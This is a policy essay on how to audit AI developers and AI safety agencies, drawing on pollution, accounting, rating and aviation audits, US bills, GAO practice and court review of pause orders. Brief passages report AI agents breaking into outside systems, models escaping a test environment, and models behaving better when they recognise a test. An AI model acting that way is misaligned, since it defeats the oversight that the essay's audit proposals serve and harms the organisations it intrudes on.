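An AI safety agency with a few dozen testers can't read every log at every frontier developer, so most current plans leave much of the checking to private auditors. The agency also needs checking, which is the job of state audit offices.

A private auditor is usually paid by the companies it examines, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A state auditor doesn't need the agency's money or goodwill, but it can't give the agency orders and relies on the legislature to act on its reports.

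### How an audit works

The yearly audit of an American company's accounts is the usual model. The company's directors choose an accounting firm, and the company pays it. The accountants question staff and check a sample of transactions against contracts and bank records. The company then publishes their opinion on whether the accounts are fair. A regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), later inspects a selection of the firm's audits.

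An audit can fail because the company picks an auditor known to be lenient or threatens to take its business elsewhere. Even an honest auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if they see only the documents the company selects. A report that stays inside the company can't lead to a penalty. If nobody checks the auditors, an audit firm that skips the work can charge less than one that does it.

### The Gujarat experiment

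The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the plant and the state's pollution board. The rules seemed strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

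*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

The researchers and the pollution board then changed the rules for some of the plants. Their experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private audit firm. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

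- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that soot and dust from boilers exceeded the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, while the colleges found that it did at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal.

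The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation is a measure of how much readings vary). The drop was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and it came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the board saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because it shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11 if the few most extreme readings are capped.

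The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group without it. The changes probably also depend on each other. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and repeating the readings does little if plants keep hiring whoever is lenient. In 2015 the pollution board made random assignment part of its regular rules.

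Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the board acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten. Brazil's audits also worked mainly through the threat of legal consequences, although public employees carried them out.

Auditing AI differs from auditing factory pollution in two ways. First, a pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a college can measure it again ten days later. An agency could likewise rerun an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, but repeating a judgement that a developer's safety plan is "adequate" would be much harder. Second, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model. If three auditors share six developers, an auditor knows that random assignment will soon send it back to a company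 it has already examined.

### Enron, mortgage ratings and the 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron while Enron hid its debts in partnerships it had set up. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen stopped assigning him Enron's questions. Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of documents about Enron before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

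Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers the accounting firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees, so it doesn't depend on money from the firms it inspects. The act also stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required directors who are independent of management to choose the auditor. But companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to make companies change their audit firm regularly, but Congress only required the partner in charge of the audit to rotate.

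Inspecting auditors seems to help. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection were more willing to report weak internal controls or doubts about whether a client would survive. But inspection depends on firms not knowing in advance which audits will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG, another large accounting firm, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. One of these people had just joined from the PCAOB. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

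Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging borrowers instead. A bank selling a bundle of mortgages could then ask several agencies what grade they would give it and hire the most generous. Many investors could hold only highly rated debt, so a high grade was useful to them too, even if it was wrong. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

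In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign a credit rating agency to each complex security, an approach much like the Gujarat experiment. The final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Rating agencies still mostly work for the borrowers they rate.

Competition between rating agencies didn't fix the problem either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, ratings from the two established agencies became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Competition may also lower standards among AI auditors where the company being examined picks the auditor, yet supporters of licensed private auditors often rely on competition to raise them.

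The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated Boeing's 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. The FAA has long delegated work this way because it lacks the staff and expertise to examine every part of an aircraft. The 737 MAX had a new system that could push the plane's nose down automatically on a signal from a single sensor. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn how powerful it had become. The system helped cause two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

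In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. They knew the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but they depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. A December 2020 law gave the FAA more say over who does this work and forbade companies to interfere with those employees. An AI agency that let developers certify their own models because it couldn't hire enough testers would run the same risk of employers putting pressure on the people who certify.

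### What an audit of a frontier developer can establish

Auditors can answer some factual questions about an AI developer. With the test plan and the logs, they can establish whether the company ran its tests for biological weapons risks before release. They can also check who has access to a model's weights and test the security by trying to break in. This resembles ordinary accounting and security work, which private firms know how to do.

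It is much harder to establish that a model is safe. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of its uses. The chance that it behaves well in n independent test runs is

(1 − r)^n

An auditor who sees no failures in n test runs can be 95% confident only that the model's failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the model could still fail once in every 1,000 uses. If people use it ten million times a day, that is up to 10,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test, though some recent models do.

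Auditors can learn more about a model when they have more access to it. In a black-box test, the auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers, as a customer would. In a white-box test, the auditor can also examine the weights or train the model further, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Gray-box tests fall in between. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors also need information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

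The incidents of 2026 support their point about company records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May, two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Both companies already held the evidence, so an auditor with the right to search logs might have found it earlier.

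Anthropic's models escaped from a test environment that an outside company ran. An auditor that tests models for dangerous abilities therefore needs good security, and someone has to check that security too.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). These range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would still work if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. A scale like this would at least stop a company from presenting a two-week test as proof that its model is safe.

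An auditor who finds a problem still can't make the company fix it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most AI developers, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They want a supervisor with the authority to stop a system, but would start with something a company can do alone, such as publishing who inside it can say no. Their review of 50 older mechanisms, from referees to arms inspections, found that almost all began with a single rule. This is a reasonable argument for starting small, but starting small leaves the auditor dependent on the company until a law follows.

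### How the AI schemes compare

The original version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence if sued for harm. A developer seeking that defence wants the certificate more than a thorough examination, like a bank that needed a top credit rating. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take complaints. Registration makes it possible to bar a dishonest auditor, but the state would first have to discover the dishonesty.

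Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which is the main difference between it and the frontier AI laws in California and New York, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. The Gujarat results suggest that requiring a company to hire an auditor achieves little if the company chooses the auditor and nobody repeats the work.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, distinguishes between the bill's two kinds of audit. One checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and the other assesses whether that framework is good enough. A developer with a weak framework could still pass the first, so the second matters more.

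The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year to check that it follows its framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with AI safety experts but needs no licence, and nobody has the specific job of checking its work. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The text is unclear about how much officials would see. One clause would let them get the redacted report on request, but another would require the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

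Only the largest developers would also need the assessment. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would hire a licensed independent verification organisation, or verifier, which would report at least every six months. Several rules address the weaknesses that earlier audits revealed:

- The government receives the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't hold it back.
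- The verifier must describe any limits the developer placed on its access.
- A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
- The under secretary can order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding.
- A verifier can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that would have worked.

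The last rule gives a verifier a reason to report problems, since a warning protects its licence. But a disaster may be rare enough that a lenient verifier can keep its clients for years. Repeating some assessments would expose leniency sooner. Suppose a tough report costs the verifier C in expected business, its licence is worth L, and the government discovers a false report with probability q. Honesty pays if

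q × L > C

If a tough report puts a fifth of a $5 million contract at risk, C is $1 million. If the auditor's licence is worth $20 million, q, the chance that a false report is caught, has to exceed 5%. An agency that rechecks 20% of reports and catches half of the false ones it rechecks would catch 10% of false reports. These numbers are invented, but modest checking could be enough if the real ones are similar. The FRONTIER Act permits extra assessments but doesn't require any, so an agency short of staff might never order one.

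Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, says the bill "licenses competing verification organizations" and lets them improve their methods without waiting for Congress. Rep. Lori Trahan's office defended the June draft by arguing that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. They can probably hire faster and pay better. But the developer would choose its own verifier, as banks chose their rating agencies.

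Trahan's revised version would let the government assign the verifier. If it did so routinely, verifiers would no longer be rewarded for leniency. The details that made assignment work in Gujarat, including who sets the fee and who pays it, are still undecided. The July text would not provide a central fund, because its fee on developers covers only the cost of registration.

The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits. If a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they can show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the government's rules is protected even then. No small organisation could insure itself against a $100 billion disaster, so few would enter the market without protection. Congress could instead cap what a careless verifier has to pay, which would leave verifiers under some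 of the pressure that accountants face from lawsuits.

Timing is another weakness. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the government licenses the first one that can take on a client. If the new office is slow, or no applicant is independent enough of the AI industry, the assessments don't start.

The White House Accord gives developers the most freedom. After Enron, Congress gave independent directors the job of choosing the auditor. But under the accord, companies are to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026, a month before the deadline for forming an independent board committee. The published deadlines don't specify who receives the auditors' reports or who checks their work.

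| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Plant and pollution board | Pollution board, on paper |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Plant and pollution board | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings |
| US company accounts since 2002 | Independent directors | Company | Shareholders and the public | PCAOB |
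| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | Developer | Developer | Developer, then the government and the public | Nobody in particular |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (bill) | Developer, with government assignment as an option in Trahan's version | Developer | Government and developer at the same time | Under secretary |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Developer | Developer | Not settled by the deadlines | Not settled by the deadlines |

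A law requiring some form of audit has a fair chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already support third-party auditing (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The two groups may not support the same kind of audit, though. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. If the law lets developers choose their auditors, a developer that dislikes strict audits could pick a lenient one.

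### Which tests the government should run itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein and colleagues) divides an audit into three jobs: designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In the nine regimes it compares, public bodies did more of this work where a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risk was poorly understood, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Public bodies are heavily involved in audits of aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

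On this basis, Stein and colleagues would give public bodies a direct part in gray-box and white-box tests, and leave most black-box tests and checks of management and security to private firms. They would also prefer that the government appoint auditors, because auditors would then have a reason to do good work rather than to be lenient with a company to win its next contract.

The comparison describes how the nine regimes work, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure whether they work well. Some of their measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to judge how much the public cares about an industry's risks. Aviation is also an awkward model, because the 737 MAX was approved under a system in which the public regulator was formally in charge.

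The case for government testing is still strong where weapons are involved. A white-box test of whether a model can help someone build biological weapons may require the model's weights, classified knowledge of what an attacker lacks, and a record of the answers that would help one. The fewer organisations that hold these, the better, and a government already has cleared staff and secure buildings. Government testers also don't depend on the developer for future contracts. They may still face pressure from ministers who want the industry to grow, so an outside body should be able to see what they tested and what they did with the results.

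### What state audit offices do

State audit offices began by checking the government's accounts, and most now also carry out performance audits, which assess whether a programme achieves its purpose at a reasonable cost. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually starts one because a law requires it or a congressional committee requests it. Its staff set criteria for good performance, examine files and interview officials. The audited agency can comment on a draft before GAO publishes its findings with numbered recommendations.

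An agency that receives recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) must then tell Congress in writing what it has done about them. GAO tracks each recommendation on its website until the agency carries it out or GAO stops pursuing it. GAO reports that agencies carry out roughly 70 to 75% within four years. That figure slightly overstates GAO's influence, because auditors can choose recommendations that an agency is likely to accept.

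Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) works similarly. Its reports go to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which questions the senior civil servant responsible, and the government replies formally to the committee's recommendations. The law bars the NAO from questioning the merits of a policy, so it could ask whether the AI Security Institute had tested the models it planned to test, but not whether ministers were right to remove bias from the institute's remit.

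The most useful audit of an AI safety agency would examine the findings it dropped, which don't appear in its court record. A state auditor can open the files, count how many incident reports staff read and how many led to action, and ask why the rest did not. It can also check whether senior officials changed a test result before publication. Developers' secrets should be a manageable obstacle, because GAO has staff with security clearances and can give Congress a restricted version of a report. But intelligence agencies have often resisted GAO's requests, which could hinder an audit if the National Security Agency ran the tests.

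The FRONTIER Act would give GAO a narrower task, an annual report on the market for verifiers. The report would cover how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out of the market and how independent existing verifiers are of the AI industry. Congress could use it to spot a verifier that had come to depend on one developer. The bill doesn't require GAO to examine the under secretary's office, so a committee would have to ask for that separately.

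### A fake company and a real licence

GAO's work on the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, shows what a government auditor can do to a safety regulator. The NRC licenses companies that use radioactive material, such as builders who measure soil density with gauges containing it. With enough of this material, terrorists could build a dirty bomb, which spreads radiation with ordinary explosives. In 2003 GAO recommended that the NRC check applicants more carefully before licensing them.

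Four years later GAO tested whether the NRC had done so. Its investigators invented a company and applied for a licence, which the NRC sent within 28 days without visiting the company. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on how much they could buy, and two suppliers agreed to sell them gauges that together held a dangerous quantity of material. They also applied to Maryland, which issues its own licences, but withdrew when officials there said they would inspect the premises.

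The NRC suspended its licensing as soon as GAO told it the result, and then required staff to visit or meet unknown applicants. GAO tried again with three fake applications and reported in 2016 that two had failed. The third succeeded, and the investigators used the licence to arrange purchases that together made a more dangerous quantity than any single purchase. GAO recommended that sellers check with the regulator that a buyer's licence is genuine, even for smaller amounts. The NRC had still not required this in 2022, when GAO reported that its investigators had used forged licences to buy radioactive material and have it shipped.

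GAO's first test quickly led to a real improvement, but the NRC left a known gap open for at least six years. A report without a fake-company test would probably have had less effect, since the NRC had already received GAO's advice in 2003 and its staff believed they were checking applicants properly. As with the return visits in Gujarat, the people being examined didn't know which case was the test.

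GAO could do the same to an AI safety body. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could apply for a verifier's licence in the name of a company with no AI experts, or submit an incident report with an obvious contradiction and see whether anyone asks about it.

### When nobody follows up

A good audit changes little if the agency ignores it and nobody makes the agency act. In 2026 GAO reported that the FAA was modernising air traffic systems through thousands of separate projects without a master schedule, which raised the risk of disruption. On 13 November a failure in the FAA's communications stopped flights across the country. Officials traced it to a router problem and an overloaded network during work to replace old copper wires. Greenblatt (2026), in the opinion piece *Sinister Plot to Install ‘Project 2025’ Operative Is Busted*, presents GAO's report as a warning that the FAA should have heeded.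 A master schedule might not have prevented a router fault, but GAO had identified the right kind of risk.

Regular public grading is one way to keep pressure on agencies. For nearly a decade, Congress, with GAO's help, graded the 24 largest federal agencies on how well they managed their computer systems and held hearings on the grades twice a year. The House Oversight Committee stopped the hearings in 2023, and nobody has published grades since September 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Walkinshaw Eyes FITARA Revival, Major Federal IT and Cybersecurity Reforms*. The committee no longer wanted the information, though GAO could still have supplied it.

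GAO's own independence is also in doubt. Its last head finished his 15-year term in December 2025. By law, a commission of ten members of Congress from both parties recommends at least three candidates, but the president can nominate somebody else. In November 2026 a Senate committee scheduled a hearing for Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office. Greenblatt reports that the commission's Democratic members complained that they had less than 24 hours to suggest names and never interviewed anyone. Greenblatt has a stake in the argument, since he was an inspector general until President Trump dismissed him in 2025. But GAO audits the budget office, and its next head could decide until the early 2040s how closely the agency examines the government's AI testers.

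## What the body needs from courts

An auditor can report that a developer ignored its own safety plan, but if the developer then refuses to change anything, the agency needs a court to enforce its orders. Courts also check that the agency's decisions are lawful, and sometimes stop politicians from dismantling it.

### Collecting a fine

For decades Congress let many American agencies fine a company after a hearing before the agency's own judge. The Supreme Court restricted this in June 2024 in *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The SEC, which regulates securities, had fined hedge fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 for fraud, and the Court ruled 6–3 that he had a right to a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of civil cases that the old common-law courts heard. Those courts handled claims meant to punish, and securities fraud closely resembles the fraud they dealt with. Justice Sotomayor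 warned in her dissent that the ruling put more than 200 statutes in doubt.

In June 2026 the Court approved a way around the problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies about $196 million in total for how they handled customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a company fined this way can pay and appeal to a court without a jury, or do nothing and wait for the Justice Department to sue. If the department sues, a jury hears the whole case from the start and the FCC's findings carry no weight. The Court ruled 8–1 that this is constitutional, because the FCC's order binds nobody until a court has ruled.

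An AI agency could likewise investigate, hold a hearing and announce a fine, but a developer that refused to pay would owe nothing until the government won at trial. To stay close to the FCC's procedure, Congress would also have to leave out interest and penalties for not paying. The process can be slow. Journalists exposed the phone companies' practices in 2018, the FCC fined the companies in 2024, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2026.

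The Justice Department also has to agree to bring the case. In the earlier example, a violation had a 4.8% chance of ending in a sanction, so the fine had to reach about $1.04 billion to outweigh a gain of $50 million. If the department took only 70% of the cases the agency sent it, the chance would fall to about 3.4% and the fine would have to reach about $1.49 billion. Congress can remove this step by letting the agency bring its own lawsuits. It could also let companies choose between the agency's judge and a jury, since many might prefer the agency's hearing because it is cheaper.

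*Jarkesy* left room for agencies to decide cases about duties that have no common-law equivalent. A fine for missing an incident-report deadline might qualify, but a fine for lying about a model's safety looks much like one for fraud. An AI statute should therefore set separate procedures for the two kinds of fines, so that if a court rejects one procedure, the other stays in place.

JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) reports that in *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided the same day as the FCC case, the Court ruled that courts can make a wrongdoer hand over illegal profits even if no victim can prove a loss. This remedy would suit AI safety, where a skipped test may harm nobody. But a company that gives up its profit only when the government catches it still comes out ahead on average, so an agency would need fines as well.

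A judge can act without a jury to enforce an order to pause a model, because the order isn't a fine. A developer that disobeys the judge is in contempt of court and can face escalating daily penalties. A registration law could reduce the need for court enforcement. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes making developers register frontier models and penalising businesses that buy access to unregistered ones. Suspending a registration would then act as an "off-switch", because customers would have to stop using the model even while its developer challenged the suspension. Suspension would have less effect on a model whose weights are public, since many of its users don't buy access.

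### Alpine's challenge to FINRA

Demis Hassabis's plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers, raises another constitutional question. Private bodies may help regulate an industry only if a public agency keeps final authority.

FINRA tried to expel the broker Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure, and Alpine sued. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes Alpine's argument as a dilemma: if FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much government power without enough supervision, and if it is part of the government, nobody appointed its hearing officers as the Constitution requires.

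In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a narrow victory, ruling that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because it forces a company to close its securities business, and a later review can't undo that (Yale Journal on Regulation). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. In April 2026 a district judge dismissed seven of Alpine's eight claims, finding that FINRA is a private body under sufficient SEC oversight (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). The eighth claim, that firms facing FINRA's penalties are entitled to a jury, has to go directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). Alpine told Financial Planning that it would appeal.

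Under this reasoning, a private AI regulator could probably run tests and write rules as long as a public agency could overrule it. Keeping a model off the market is closer to expulsion, particularly for a developer with one main product. Congress would be wise to have the public agency review such a decision before it takes effect. The agency would need enough experts of its own to do this within days, and avoiding that expense is one reason to use a private regulator.

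### Who decides what the statute means

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats. The statute let the agency put observers on board but was unclear about who paid for them on herring boats. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

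A similar dispute would arise if an AI agency put inspectors in developers' offices and billed the developers for them. Congress would need to state in the law that developers pay, and to define the law's terms. The July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control". Before 2024, courts would probably have accepted a reasonable definition from the under secretary. Now a judge would decide whether an agent's escape from a test environment counts as loss of control, even if the judge had never seen such an environment.

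*Loper Bright* allows Congress to let an agency define a term, if the statute clearly says so. The courts then check only that the agency stays within the limits Congress set and gives good reasons. Delegation is the better choice for technical terms likely to be out of date in two years. It is riskier for the agency's main powers, because the Court also requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. The power to stop a model that millions of people use should therefore be in the statute itself.

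*Loper Bright* did not change how judges treat an agency's view of the facts. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. An AI agency could rely on that deference if it had done the science and written it down.

### A pause order in an American court

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act's emergency power and the commerce secretary orders a developer to suspend a model because government tests suggest it could help someone make a pathogen. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer thinks the tests are wrong, sues, and asks the court to pause the order while the case continues.

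This first request may decide everything. The judge considers whether the developer is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money can't later repair, how that compares with the harm to others, and where the public interest lies. Judge Richard Posner put the idea into a formula in 1986. The court should grant the request if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the probability that the developer will win its case, H₁ is the harm it suffers if a bad order stays in force, and H₂ is the harm to everyone else if the court suspends a good one. Take a loss of $50 million from the pause, and the earlier figure of a one in a thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster, which is an expected harm of $100 million. The judge should suspend the order only if the developer has more than a two in three chance of winning. If the chance of disaster is one in a hundred, the developer needs better than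 a 95% chance, and if it is one in a hundred thousand, about 2% is enough. Judges rarely calculate like this, and nobody could give them a reliable figure for the disaster. But the formula shows why a court would hesitate to lift an order about biological weapons even if it doubted the evidence.

Two lawsuits by Anthropic give an idea of the timing. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon used two statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued under one in a district court in California and under the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

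Lin (2026), the judge in California, suspended the measures after 17 days, but her order still let the Pentagon lawfully switch suppliers. The court in Washington refused similar relief on 8 April, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full rulings took 171 days in California and 200 in Washington. Both would have come too late for the imaginary developer, because a 45-day provisional order followed by one 90-day final order would expire after 135 days. A court can still rule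 on an expired order if the government is likely to repeat it, but that would help the next developer more than this one.

At the full hearing, the judge would ask whether the secretary had looked at the relevant evidence and explained how it led to her decision. The secretary would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, but she would normally have to defend the order with the reasons and evidence she had when she issued it. An agency that writes its reasons only after acting is therefore likely to lose.

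A developer might also decide not to sue. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep two models away from all foreign nationals, and the company switched both off for everyone (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and the department lifted the order after the company added safeguards (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). A customer did sue and planned to ask for an interim ruling (The Next Web, 2026), but the order lasted less than three weeks.

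Anthropic might have had little chance in court anyway. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a 2021 case about files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing certain export-control decisions. The June order was a different kind of decision, so the case is only a rough guide. A statute written for AI could give developers a more reliable way to get a hearing than export law does.

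### The same order in the EU courts

If the European Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, the developer has a little over two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. The order stays in force in the meantime, but the court's president can suspend it if the developer has a plausible case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has interests that outweigh the public's. Losing money usually doesn't count as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, so a large developer would find the test hard to meet.

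Amazon passed this test in September 2023, when the president of the General Court suspended the company's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed the suspension because the public interest in the law outweighed Amazon's losses.

The closest precedent for restricting a dangerous AI model is a 2002 ruling on animal feed. In 1998 EU governments banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster, because they feared it would breed resistant bacteria that could infect people. Their own scientific committee thought the evidence didn't justify a ban. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued, but the General Court upheld the ban. It held that public authorities may act before anyone has proved a danger, as long as the risk is more than hypothetical and they have assessed the science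 as thoroughly as they can. Authorities may also depart from expert advice if they give scientific reasons of comparable quality. The Commission would probably rely on this ruling if experts disagreed about a test result.

EU judges leave difficult technical judgements to the Commission unless it has made an obvious mistake, but they still check whether the evidence is accurate, complete and able to support the conclusion. They have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its position in the chip market, and the litigation over that fine ended only in 2024, when Intel won. Appeals to the Court of Justice, which are limited to questions of law, account for part of such delays.

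The table compares how long some companies waited after filing.

| Case | Decision on interim relief | First full judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, California | 17 days, granted | 171 days |
| Anthropic, Washington | 30 days, refused | 200 days |
| ByteDance v Commission (rules for large platforms) | About 3 months, refused | 8 months, on a fast track |
| Microsoft v Commission (competition law) | About 6 months, refused | More than 3 years |
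| Pfizer v Council (virginiamycin) | About 5 months, refused | More than 3 years |

A European pause order would therefore probably stay in force for at least several months. This favours the Commission and makes the quality of its first decision more important, because a developer with a safe model could lose most of that model's commercial life before winning in court.

### Why judges should check a pause closely

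Safety agencies will sometimes stop safe models, even with good tests. Suppose that one new model in fifty is dangerous, and that the agency's test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged models would be safe. A flagged model would still have a 27% chance of being dangerous, which may justify a short pause. But the agency needs someone to make it run a second test before it turns a pause into a ban.

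A government can also use safety powers to punish a company it dislikes. The OSCE's *Anti-Corruption Commissions* warns that politicians can turn an agency and its special powers against their opponents. After *Slaughter*, an American president can dismiss an agency head who refuses to use the agency this way, so the courts have become a more important safeguard.

The California case shows what close review can uncover. In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied mainly on the claim, which the government later abandoned, that Anthropic could secretly access its models once the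 military had installed them. The defense secretary had also threatened, days before, to declare the company essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with thinking it a saboteur. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but objected to a ban on any defense contractor doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

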